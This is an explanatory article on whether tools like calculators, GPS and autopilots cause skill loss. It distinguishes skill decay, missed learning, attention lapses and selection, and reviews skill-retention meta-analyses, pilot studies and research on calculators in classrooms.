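# Do tools make people lose skills? The evidence from calculators, GPS and autopilots

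## Four different things called skill loss

Deskilling is the loss of a human ability after a tool takes over the task that used to exercise it. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, traces worry about it back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BCE, in which an Egyptian king turns down the gift of writing because he expects it to make people forgetful.

Three modern claims about skill loss now come up mostly as comparisons in arguments about AI: that calculators ruined arithmetic, that GPS ruined people's sense of direction, and that autopilots have produced pilots who cannot fly by hand. Kotsko says in *Spare Capacity* that the people who warned against calculators were right. Machajewski (2026) calls the GPS claim "true but radically incomplete" in *Nobody Misses Being Lost*. Appiah mentions the pilot whose hand-flying has gone rusty as a familiar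 figure.

The claim that adults have lost arithmetic skill is true if those who once did sums quickly have become slower or less accurate on paper since they began to carry a calculator. It does not apply to people who never learned long division.

A driver who has followed spoken GPS directions across a city for a year and still cannot sketch the route has failed to learn that city. Losing the ability to learn any city would be much more serious, but the phrase "sense of direction" blurs the two. The claim that GPS weakens navigation skills could also have cause and effect reversed, if poor navigators are the people who rely on GPS most.

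Flying by hand requires two sets of skills. Pilots use hand-eye flying skills to scan the instruments and move the controls to hold speed, height and course. They use cognitive flying skills to keep track of where the aircraft is, what comes next and which instrument is wrong. Years of autopilot use might weaken one set, both or neither. A pilot who reacts late when the autopilot disconnects may still have both sets of skills but not have been paying attention.

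### The four meanings

Skill decay is a measured drop in a person's ability to do something they could once do, caused by not practising it. A woman who has parked her own cars for twenty years buys one that parks itself, and three years later she needs four attempts to park a borrowed van. She may not have known she had got worse. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals can be unaware of how far their skills have decayed, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they have lost skills.

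Missed learning means a person never acquired a skill or piece of knowledge because the tool did the work during practice. The woman's son learned to drive in the self-parking car and has never parked a car himself. Medical writers call this never-skilling, and they use mis-skilling for learning a wrong method from a machine's errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms alongside deskilling. Missed learning is harder to spot than decay. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI as Teammate* that a skill that never formed does not show up as a decline in tests that assume earlier competence. They add that there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees.

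An attention lapse is a momentary failure to follow or check a machine by someone who still has the skill to do so. Mud covers the parking sensor, so the woman hears no beep as she reverses towards a bollard, and she does not look round, although she would have seen it if she had. Researchers usually call this complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, list the elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and a failure follows. Experts do this as well as novices, so extra skill does not reliably prevent it. Willpower does not reliably prevent it either over a long enough shift. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not keep up efficient attention for hours.

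Selection is a difference in skill that arises because people with weaker skills use the tool more, not because the tool weakened those skills. The woman's neighbour bought the same car because he has always dreaded parking. Anyone who compared owners of self-parking cars with other drivers would blame the car for his bad parking.

### One gap, four histories

In an invented example, a supermarket chain employs 200 cashiers. Half use new tills that display the change due, and half use old tills and work out the change in their heads. One morning the chain turns off the displays and tests all the cashiers on 140 purchases, one after another at a fixed pace. The cashiers from the new tills get 60 per cent right and the others get 70 per cent. This is an unaided test, which people take without the tool. Only an unaided test can show loss of the underlying skill, but it cannot by itself show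 what caused the ten-point gap.

The first possibility is skill decay, in which both groups scored 70 five years ago, before the new tills arrived, and the users have since fallen to 60.

Or suppose that all 200 started as beginners who scored 40, and all of them improved. The cashiers at the old tills reached 70 through daily practice. The others stopped improving at 60 because their tills did most of the sums.

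To illustrate an attention lapse, suppose the chain freezes the displays without telling anyone. The users read out the frozen figure for the first 20 purchases before they notice. They then get 70 per cent of the remaining 120 right, the same as their colleagues, so overall they get 84 out of 140 right, or 60 per cent.

Selection can look like skill loss even when nobody's skill changes. The chain let its cashiers choose whether to use the new tills. Those who found sums hard chose them, and they scored 60 both before and after the switch.

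Each history predicts different results once the chain measures something more:

| Cause of the gap | Users' score before the new tills | If a lottery decides who gets a new till | Users' score after a week of practice | Users' score with a warning that the display is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | 70 | Gap appears among experienced cashiers | Close to 70 | 60 |
| Missed learning | 40, as beginners | Gap appears among new recruits | A little over 60 | 60 |
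| Attention lapse | 70 | Gap appears, but only without a warning | 70, with or without the practice | 70 |
| Selection | 60 | No gap | A little over 60 | 60 |

The earlier baseline is the most useful of these measurements, but it is also the one researchers most often lack, because few people think to test a skill before the tool arrives. Having people practice and then retesting them is a weaker substitute. This works only if people relearn an old skill faster than they learn a new one, and it does not separate missed learning from selection.

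Even so, the speed of recovery is informative. In *Nobody Forgot Math With Calculators*, the database blogger way0utwest (2026) describes studying calculus for years, but now reaching for a phone to do simple sums and struggling every autumn to work out 16 divided by 7 when scoring volleyball players. The ratios come back after a few weeks, so this looks like decay. Other coaches in the post rely on apps and don't know how to work out 17 over 4 attempts. Nobody tested them before they used the apps, so they may never have learned, or they may have taken to the apps because they were bad at division.

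Real gaps in skill often have more than one cause. If the till users had scored 66 before the switch and the others had scored 70 both before and after, four points of the ten-point gap would be due to selection and six to decay. One cause can also strengthen another. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two explanations for why heavy GPS users navigate worse: they lack practice, or they were weaker navigators to begin with. It notes that both may be true, because people who doubt their sense of direction turn to GPS, practise less and then rely on it more. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023), a case study of automation in accounting, traces a longer cycle in which relying on the software made workers complacent and their complacency then eroded their skills, which neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed.

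### How to read the numbers

A ten-point difference on a test of change-giving cannot be compared directly with a ten-point difference on a test of map drawing. Effect sizes can be compared across tests. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. If the cashiers' scores have a spread of 20 points, a ten-point difference gives an effect size of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5.

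The two groups would still overlap a great deal. If scores followed a bell curve, the average user of a new till would outscore about 31 per cent of the other cashiers, and a randomly chosen user would outscore a randomly chosen non-user about 36 per cent of the time.

*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports a real gap of about this size. Drivers who use GPS for the whole of a journey to a new destination rated their own sense of direction at 89.89 on average, while those who use it for a new route to a usual destination rated theirs at 95.45. With a spread of about 11.5, the effect size is a little under 0.5. These are self-ratings, and an unaided test might give a different answer.

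When people use a tool to varying degrees, researchers usually report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1 the two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The cashiers' gap corresponds to an r of about −0.24 between using a new till and scoring well. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in scores that goes along with till use, here about 6 per cent. Topete and colleagues treat an r of 0.20 as a small to medium effect and calculated that they would need 191 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one, so smaller studies can easily miss it.

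A confidence interval estimates how far a result could be off because of which people happened to be studied. For the 200 cashiers, the 95 per cent interval around the ten-point gap runs from about 4.5 to 15.5. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true gap. With only ten cashiers in each group, the interval would run from about −9 to 29, so the data would be compatible with no gap or even a small advantage for the users. The interval accounts only for chance, so if weak cashiers chose the new tills, a study of a million cashiers would give a very narrow interval around a gap that the tills did not cause.

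A study's design can protect against that kind of error. A cross-sectional study measures everyone once, as the supermarket did, and compares users with non-users. It is cheap, but it can't separate decay from selection, in which people's abilities affect whether they use the tool. Selection can also make a tool look beneficial. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be because technology protects the ageing mind, or because people whose memory is failing stop using computers.

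A longitudinal study measures the same people at least twice. The first measurement provides a baseline, so researchers don't mistake differences that existed from the start for losses. The results can still mislead if something else changes along with use of the tool. For example, a man who feels his memory slipping may start using GPS on every trip, and GPS would then seem to have caused his later decline.

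In a randomised study, chance decides who gets the tool. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways, which removes selection as an explanation for any later gap. That gap can reflect decay only if the participants already had the skill; among beginners, it is missed learning. Researchers can't stop half a city from using GPS for ten years, so experiments tend to be short, and claims about decades of use have to rely on the weaker designs.

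### When a lost skill matters

A person can lose a skill and be better off. Someone who keeps a diary and has a slightly worse memory for dates will still miss fewer appointments. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to an outside aid such as a diary or phone. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* found that it improved performance but weakened memory. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, reminders can cut memory errors in laboratory tasks by a factor of ten or more.

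As a rough calculation with the invented cashiers, suppose the new till gives the right change 99 per cent of the time and breaks down on one day in 200. A cashier whose skill has decayed from 70 to 60 per cent then averages about 98.8 per cent over the year. If the cashier's skill had stayed at 70 per cent, the average would be 0.05 percentage points higher. A cashier at an old till averages 70 per cent.

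So the decay is real but does almost no harm. It would matter a great deal if lacking the skill on a single bad day could kill people, which is why nobody judges hand flying by average results. A lost skill matters most clearly when the tool fails, but even then not everyone needs to have kept it. Appiah gives the example of the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic celestial navigation out of concern about GPS jamming. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, but a fleet may need only a few who can.

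Losing a skill also matters if other skills depend on it. Mental arithmetic might be worth keeping because it helps with algebra, or with judging whether a loan is affordable. How much these abilities depend on practising arithmetic is an empirical question, and way0utwest reports that the grasp of concepts stayed strong while the ability to do quick sums was lost. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses autonomy to decide which skills matter. It accepts the pocket calculator but argues that people should keep the general capacities they use to make informed decisions and govern themselves together.

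Finally, a person may need the skill to check the tool. Kotsko complains that people without a feel for numbers have no "gut check" when they key in a wrong figure, so they cannot use even a calculator responsibly. An overseer, meaning a person responsible for checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does, constantly needs this kind of skill. How much skill a check takes varies with the task. A cashier can catch 45.00 entered in place of 4.50 with a rough estimate, while someone looking for the flaw in a long legal argument may need to know nearly as much law as they would need to write it.

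## How fast unused skills fade when no tool is involved

Since the early 1900s, researchers have tested people who stopped practising a skill for ordinary reasons, such as finishing a course or changing jobs. Their losses give a rough upper limit on the skill decay that a tool can cause by displacing practice, because a tool can at most end practice completely. A driver who uses GPS on most trips still gets some practice on the others, and should lose less than a driver who gets none.

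### The forgetting curve

A forgetting curve plots how well people do on an unaided test against the time since they last practised. One common formula for it is

R = a(1 + bt)^−c

Here R is the score at time t, and a is the score on the day practice stopped. The constant b sets how soon the score starts to drop, and c sets how steeply it falls in the long run. If b or c is zero, the person forgets nothing.

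Suppose a learner scores 90 per cent when practice stops, and that b is 3 per month and c is 0.3. After one month the score is 90 × 4^−0.3, or about 59 per cent. After twelve months it is 90 × 37^−0.3, or about 30 per cent. The learner loses about 31 points in the first month and about 29 over the next eleven. A researcher who measured only the first month and assumed the loss would continue at the same rate would predict a score of zero before the end of the third month.

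### What the pooled studies found

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, which pooled the results of many studies to get an average effect. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports that they drew 189 data points from 53 articles that compared performance before and after a period without practice. People lost almost nothing within a day. After more than a year, they had lost well over one standard deviation (Tatel gives 1.40 in one place and 1.27 in another). Longer gaps tended to produce larger losses, with a correlation of about 0.5.

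About half of Arthur and colleagues' data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2 per cent from gaps of more than a year. They also mixed very different kinds of skill. Tatel therefore repeated the analysis with studies from the same period, but included only procedural skills, meaning learned actions with a physical component, such as juggling or inserting a breathing tube. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

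| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, physical skills scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

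The loss doesn't rise steadily in either column because the rows cover different tasks. In the older analysis, people had lost more after a week than after one to three months, which can't be how any single skill fades. Tatel points out that some of the older studies had people memorise nonsense syllables, which they may well forget within days. Without such tasks, the loss in the first week nearly disappears.

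The newest synthesis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) by Tatel and the psychologist Phillip Ackerman, is much larger, covering 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats the time without regular use as a continuous number of months instead of sorting it into bins. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, while speed and mixed measures of speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the mixed measures.

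The accuracy figure can be worked out from the thesis, in which training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The line fitted to the later loss of accuracy starts at 0.25 standard deviations and rises by about 0.08 a month, so the loss after 6.5 months is 0.25 + 6.5 × 0.08 = 0.77, or about half of the gain. After a year it is 1.18. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would by then do better than only about 12 per cent of newly trained people.

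In both meta-analyses, longer gaps bring larger losses, and skills decline by about a standard deviation after six months to a year without use. The results differ mainly for the first few weeks, when physical skills hold up far better than the 1998 averages suggest. Arthur and colleagues found much more decay in accuracy than in speed (1.02 against 0.33). In the newer data, accuracy still fades slightly faster than speed, but the difference is within the margin of error.

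A steady loss per month seems to contradict the forgetting curve, but the curves Tatel tried fitted speed and mixed scores no better than a straight line. For accuracy, the curves fitted better but implied that performance eventually improves again with continued disuse, which makes no sense, so Tatel kept the line. The line shows a loss of 0.25 at zero months, which may reflect a quick early drop that a straight line cannot capture. Gawron (2019) describes such a drop in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention. Vineberg tested 200 soldiers right after basic training and again six weeks later, and their performance had fallen by 18 to 26 per cent.

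The data are also thinnest for long gaps, where a straight line and a curve would differ most. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main analysis, 218 were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. The monthly figure is a reasonable guide to the first year or so, but over ten years it would give a loss of nearly ten standard deviations, more than six times what training added.

Even within the first year, the average is a poor predictor of how much any particular skill will fade. The length of the gap accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy losses and 5 per cent of the variation in speed losses. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected, people did better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those results came from gaps of more than a week. Since people rarely improve without practice, they may have practised during the gap unknown to the researchers,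 slowed down to make fewer errors, or relearned the skill during the test. If a golfer misses the first putt by two feet and then leaves the other nine within six inches of the hole, the average score is good, but the first putt is the best measure of how much skill the golfer had kept. These effects make the measured decay smaller than the real decay.

### Procedures fade faster than control

How fast a skill fades depends partly on the task. Each month, accuracy fell 0.11 standard deviations less on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. People also retained complex tasks better than simple ones, but the real-world tasks were mostly the more complex ones, so Tatel could not tell whether the setting or the complexity made the difference. The thesis found no clear differences between medical, military and sporting skills.

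Mentally demanding skills seem to fade more. Arthur and colleagues found more decay on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, links greater decay to heavier cognitive demands and to tasks made up of separate steps with a definite end.

The classic demonstration of how unused skills fade is a flying experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer first reported in 1960 and published as a journal article in 1971. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) give the details in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA. The participants were 26 male undergraduates at the University of Illinois, none of them pilots. After four hours of classes, they practised in a Link trainer, a flight simulator, with the outside view blocked so that they had to fly on instruments. They flew the same 50-minute mission once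 a day, one group for five days and the other for ten. After about 121 days without flying, they flew the mission again.

The researchers counted errors in each procedure and measured the loss as the rise in errors divided by the number of errors possible. Across all procedures, the loss was 20.1 per cent for the group with five sessions and 16.5 per cent for the group with ten. It was largest for steps the students carried out when they did not also have to control the aircraft, at 28.2 and 20.9 per cent. Emergency procedures, which began without warning during flight, came next at 20.0 and 16.7 per cent. The loss was smallest for other steps performed in flight, at 10.2 and 11.1 per cent.

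After four months, the hand-eye skill of controlling the aircraft had held up better than the cognitive skill of knowing what to do next. The group with five sessions had become measurably worse at holding altitude, bank and airspeed, while the group with ten sessions had become measurably worse only at holding airspeed. Both groups regained their earlier standard of control within two to four sessions.

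This is a small study of beginners, none of whom had spent much more than eight hours in the simulator. Checklist errors and altitude deviations are also measured on different scales, so the results don't show that procedures fade two or three times as fast. But other experiments found the same pattern. Gawron reports that Sitterley and Berge tested people on controlling a simulated spacecraft and found that their control skills declined only moderately until three months had passed. Their performance of procedures had deteriorated badly after one month and was much worse at four. Fleishman and Parker found that people kept a complex tracking skill, holding a moving marker on target with a control stick, almost intact for 14 months.

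Gardlin and Sitterley doubt that there are two kinds of skill. They think the main difference is how organised the task is. A tracking task usually has a regular pattern in space and time, while the steps of a procedure often follow an order that people have to memorise. When experimenters made a moving target more predictable, people performed better after a break from practice. Their view would explain exceptions such as Johnson's experiment, also in Gawron's review, in which people learned to run a conveyor for painting parts. The job had 83 sequential steps and 24 numerical settings, but Johnson found no significant loss of skill after 70 days.

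The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, reports that regulators used the flying experiment as guidance when they decided how recently pilots must have flown. The rules allow pilots who have not flown for almost two years to fly by sight without passengers, but they are stricter for instrument flight. In 2014, Casner and colleagues returned to the distinction between control skills and thinking skills, this time with airline pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

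### Overlearning and savings

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. A learner who needs ten attempts to reach it and then makes another twenty has done 200 per cent overlearning. Gawron describes an experiment in which Melnick had 80 male students practise on a balance board, with between 0 and 200 per cent overlearning. Four weeks later, the students who had done 200 per cent had kept more of the skill than those who had stopped at the standard.

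The evidence is less clear on how long the advantage of extra training lasts. Ammons and colleagues gave 465 male students either one hour or eight hours of practice on a tracking task, and after two years without practice the two groups performed equally well. For shorter gaps, Gardlin and Sitterley conclude that people with more training usually lose about as much skill as people with less, but stay ahead because they started higher. They consider a person's skill at the end of training an excellent predictor of later performance.

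The monthly averages from these experiments are a limited guide to how fast tool users lose skills, because most participants had trained for only hours, days or weeks. Someone who did sums at work every day for thirty years before buying a calculator has had far more practice than any of them, and would probably lose the skill more slowly.

Savings are the share of the original practice that a person doesn't need when relearning a skill. If a skill took 20 sessions to learn and 8 to relearn, the savings are (20 − 8) ÷ 20, or 60 per cent. In the flying experiment, the students who had trained for ten sessions needed two to four to recover their control skills, which is savings of 60 to 80 per cent. Gardlin and Sitterley found that people typically returned to their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials. In some cases they recovered three-quarters of the loss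 in the first five minutes.

Even decades after people stop using a skill, they can relearn it faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes early researchers who tested this on themselves. One of them, Hill, learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly the skill came back after 25 years and again after 50. Licensed pilots also relearn quickly. Seltzer and McBrayer found that commercial pilots' performance on check flights kept declining until about five and a half years after they qualified. Gawron reports that these pilots needed only 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half of flight instruction to regain proficiency, while private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in flight.

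Someone who can warm up first may therefore hardly notice the decay. A returning cyclist wobbles for a minute and then rides normally. But people do worst on their first attempt after a gap. In an emergency they may get only one attempt, with no time for the refresher training that might quickly restore the skill. Tatel gives the example of CPR, in which the quality of the early chest compressions can decide whether the patient lives. The thesis also cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5 per cent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they were certified.

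### When professionals stop working

Researchers can rarely keep professionals away from their work for a year, but outside events sometimes do. In 2020, the pandemic grounded airline pilots and led hospitals to postpone operations. Such interruptions are close to a natural experiment on disuse alone, because people stop for reasons that have little to do with their ability and no tool does the work in the meantime. But the pilots who lose the most practice may also have the least experience, because airlines often lay off their newest pilots first.

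In 1973 Wilson had 15 naval aviators each make three carrier landings in a simulator. Some were flying regularly, some had not flown for a year and some had not flown for two. According to Gawron, those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than the current pilots, but those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. The loss seems to level off rather than continue steadily each month, although 15 people are too few to settle it. Aviators with more than 1,100 hours of flying tended to do better, which is consistent with research on overlearning.

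Caines and Danoff made a larger comparison in 1967, with 176 military pilots. Some had regular flying duties and others flew only to maintain their proficiency. Those who flew only for proficiency had more deficiencies in everything from take-off to landing, and those who had done so for at least two years had more than those who had done so for less time. Both groups had the most trouble with tasks that required them to take in information quickly while moving the controls. If the services gave flying duties to their better pilots, that could explain part of the gap.

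Other research on interrupted careers relies on people's assessments of their own skills. Tatel cites a study in which surgical trainees returning from research posts felt that their technical skills had slipped, and their supervising surgeons agreed. In another, military physicians back from deployment lacked confidence, especially in procedures they had rarely performed while away. But in Killian's 1965 research, United Air Lines second officers who had recently been promoted to first officer reported no decline, whether they had more or less than 1,000 hours of flying experience.

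None of these reports measures skill. In 1973, Hollister and colleagues asked private and commercial pilots to assess their own skill, then graded them on three test flights. According to Gawron's summary, pilots who had qualified longer ago performed worse, but performance was unrelated to the pilots' own assessments.

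## Calculators in school and the arithmetic of children who use them

Foxman and Duffin report in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* that Canon announced the first production of hand-held electronic calculators in April 1970, and that they were common in homes and workplaces by the end of the decade. American researchers soon began studying whether children who used calculators in lessons became worse at arithmetic. They tested the children, and test results are much better evidence of skill than pilots' opinions of their own flying.

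The exams taken without calculators mostly tested written arithmetic. Foxman and Duffin point out that people do not always distinguish this from mental arithmetic. Someone who complains that a young shop assistant can't add up usually means mental arithmetic, so the experiments only partly test this complaint.

### Tests with and without the calculator

In a typical experiment, some classes used calculators in their maths lessons and others did not. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980) reviews 34 studies with this design. Most of the researchers tested pupils before and after the lessons, so they could check whether the groups had started at the same level. But they generally compared whole classes instead of assigning individual pupils at random, so a class that got calculators may also have had a keener teacher.

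The researchers also had to decide whether pupils could use their calculators in the final test. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) borrows two terms from an earlier reviewer, Ray Hembree. An extension effect is the difference between the groups' results when the calculator group keeps its calculators for the test, and a maintenance effect is the difference when neither group has them.

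Only maintenance effects are evidence about skill loss, because only they come from tests taken without a calculator. Extension effects come from tests that allow one, so a pupil who doesn't know 7 × 8 can still get 56 by pressing the right keys, and a good result may show only that the calculator works. Bastani and colleagues later tested an AI tutor in the same way as maintenance studies, letting pupils practise with it and then taking it away for the exam.

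The word "maintenance" is slightly misleading, because these tests came straight after the lessons and did not measure how well pupils keep a skill over time. Ellington uses "retention" for the results of a later test.

Even the unaided tests mostly measure missed learning and not skill decay, because the pupils are still learning the skills in question.

### Hembree and the fourth grade

In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), Hembree pooled 79 research reports, which gave 529 effect sizes for achievement and attitudes. He and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a journal in 1986. The article became the standard reference, and 70 per cent of the later studies Ellington collected mentioned Hembree's work.

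Pupils of average ability who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching did better on paper-and-pencil tests, both in routine exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4 (age nine or ten in American schools), where Hembree concluded that sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Pupils of high and low ability neither gained nor lost on these tests, according to Ellington's summary. She also notes that most of the studies came from grades 3 to 9 and very few from the first years of school, so they are a poor guide to how calculators affect six-year-olds.

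Barton reports in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students* that Grade 4 pupils without calculators did slightly better in computation, but only among those of average ability. The calculator group did better in problem solving.

One possible explanation is when schools teach multiplication. American schools have usually introduced it in the second and third grades and expected children to know all their tables by the end of the fourth. A child who uses a calculator for every problem like 7 × 8 may not get enough practice to memorize the answers. If so, the harm comes from using a calculator while learning the tables, and it would appear at whatever age a school taught them.

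The result could also be due to chance. Seven grades, three ability levels and two kinds of skill allow 42 comparisons. If calculators made no difference and each comparison had a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly showing harm, there would be about one false alarm on average. The chance of at least one would be around 65 per cent if the comparisons were independent. A false alarm would be less likely if calculators really helped fourth-graders as much as they seem to have helped everyone else.

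Two later reviews did not find the same problem, although neither repeated Hembree's comparison exactly. Brian Smith pooled studies from 1984 to 1995. According to Barton, he found significantly better overall achievement among calculator users in grades 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and no significant difference in grades 4, 5, 6 and 11. But overall achievement covers more than sums on paper, and Ellington found that Smith had missed several important studies.

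In ordinary classes up to Grade 5, Ellington found a small gain of 0.07 in basic skills on unaided tests. That average rests on only seven effect sizes, and she does not report Grade 4 separately, so it could hide a small loss in that grade. Grade 4 alone is weak evidence of harm, but the explanation about multiplication tables is still worth taking seriously because a later experiment tested a very similar idea.

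### Who gained and who may have lost

Ellington looked for every study from 1983 to June 2000 and found 53 she could use, 34 of them doctoral dissertations. The dissertations make the collection more trustworthy, because students have to submit them even if they found no difference, while journals tend to favor publishing striking results. She published a journal version of the analysis in 2003.

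The table gives her main results as effect sizes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means the calculator group did better.

| Skill and pupils | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low ability | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.52) | 0.51 (0.26 to 0.76) |
| Computation, mixed ability | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) | 0.32 (0.18 to 0.46), including a few high-ability groups |
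| Computation, high ability | −0.31 (no interval) | Counted with mixed ability |
| Understanding of concepts | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.14) | 0.16 for mixed ability, 0.38 for high ability |
| Problem solving | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.22) | From −0.14 for low ability to 0.20 for other pupils in grades 6 to 12 |

In ordinary mixed classes, pupils who had learned with calculators were about as good at sums on paper as those who had not. The confidence interval rules out a loss of more than about a hundredth of a standard deviation, if the classes were comparable to begin with. The same pupils scored higher when they could use their calculators, but almost all of that gain disappeared without them.

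Weaker pupils who had learned with calculators did better even when tested without them. The effect size was 0.30, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average calculator user would outscore about 62 per cent of comparable pupils who had learned without one. This may be because a child who gets stuck on the arithmetic can't follow the rest of the lesson, and a calculator helps them keep up. But the result is based on seven effect sizes, and Ellington left out an eighth, of −1.09, as an outlier. Including it would have made the gain smaller.

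Enthusiasm could also explain the gain, since Hembree found that pupils who used calculators had better attitudes to maths. Ellington found a clear improvement in attitude, of 0.38, only with graphing calculators, which can draw the curve of an equation. Her figures do not support this explanation for calculators in general, because the changes in attitude were 0.05 up to Grade 8 and 0.11 in high school, both within the margin of error.

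The results for able pupils are more worrying. The figure of −0.31 for their computation combines ten results, which varied too much for Ellington to give a meaningful interval. They ranged from −1.33 to 0.54, and six were negative. On a broader measure of basic skills, five results averaged −0.23, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.01.

Ellington concludes that calculators neither helped nor hindered able pupils in these basic skills. This is too confident, because the interval only just includes zero and is compatible with a loss of almost half a standard deviation. In her discussion of computation, she acknowledges that calculators may have held able pupils back. The broader measure might also look worse than it should, since she excluded a strongly positive result of 1.23 as an outlier.

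Ability may not be the cause. Ellington also found a loss of 0.27 in unaided computation among pupils who used graphing calculators, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.01. This figure comes from four effect sizes, and at least two of them match effect sizes in the high-ability group to four decimal places, so the two results probably come partly from the same pupils. Those pupils may have fallen behind because of their high ability, their graphing calculators, or courses that spent less time on written methods.

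Barton's review of 52 studies of graphing technology, from beginning algebra to college calculus, gives less cause for concern. It includes 51 results on procedural skill, the ability to carry out the steps of algebra or calculus. Nine favoured the students with the technology, nine favoured those without it, and 33 showed no significant difference. This simple count gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

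Barton also describes King's meta-analysis of college maths, in which students who had learned with computers or graphing calculators did better on procedures than other students if they could use these tools in the test. Without the tools, they did worse than the other students, but not significantly.

Most of Ellington's evidence comes from older children. Nearly 70 per cent of the studies included at least one class in grades 8 to 12, and none included grade 2. The lessons with calculators lasted more than 30 school days in nearly 60 per cent of the studies, and the longest ran for 650 days. Students in seven studies took a test but had no calculator lessons. The results are therefore a good guide to the effects of calculators over a term or a year of ordinary teaching in the later grades, but not over a whole childhood.

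### The missing follow-up tests

A test at the end of term can miss harm that calculator use does to pupils' arithmetic. Two pupils might both get 80 per cent in June after one has spent months working out answers and the other checking them on a calculator. If the pupil with the calculator has learned the material less thoroughly, the difference may not appear until September.

Only three of Ellington's 53 studies included a delayed test, given two to twelve weeks after the lessons. For basic skills tested without a calculator, the four effect sizes from these studies were −0.23, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.10. The average is −0.14, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.11.

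Ellington concludes that the two groups' later scores were no different, but the data are too imprecise to establish this. Across the interval, the average calculator user would outscore anywhere from about 35 to about 55 per cent of the other pupils. All four estimates point towards a loss, but they are not independent, because at least two of them must come from the same study.

The interval is about as wide as one from a single experiment with 240 pupils. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.14 is possible, but it would need about 1,600 pupils, and more if researchers assigned whole classes instead of individuals.

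On delayed tests that allowed calculators, the average effect on basic skills was 0.39, with results ranging from −0.40 to 1.32. These tests do not show whether pupils could still do the arithmetic unaided, because a pupil who has forgotten the multiplication tables can still find the answer with a calculator.

Hembree's and Ellington's results are therefore good evidence that ordinary calculator use does not make most pupils worse at written arithmetic by the end of a course, but they offer very little evidence about the following year. People who cite the meta-analyses as proof that calculators are harmless tend not to mention this limitation, and neither do people who cite the Grade 4 result as proof that calculators are harmful.

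### Working out an answer or reading it off

Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and her former student Alexander Kmicikewycz isolated the step that a calculator replaces, working out the answer. Third-graders, aged eight or nine, spent a class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers themselves, while others read them from a calculator. All of them used a calculator to check what they had written. They then took a test that included multiplication problems they had not practised.

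Children who knew few multiplication facts did better on the test if they had worked out the answers themselves rather than using a calculator. This advantage shrank as children's knowledge increased, and for those who already knew some of their tables, a session with the calculator neither helped nor harmed. The calculator group got through more problems and made fewer errors during practice, so the session must have seemed to go better, even though the weaker children learned less from it.

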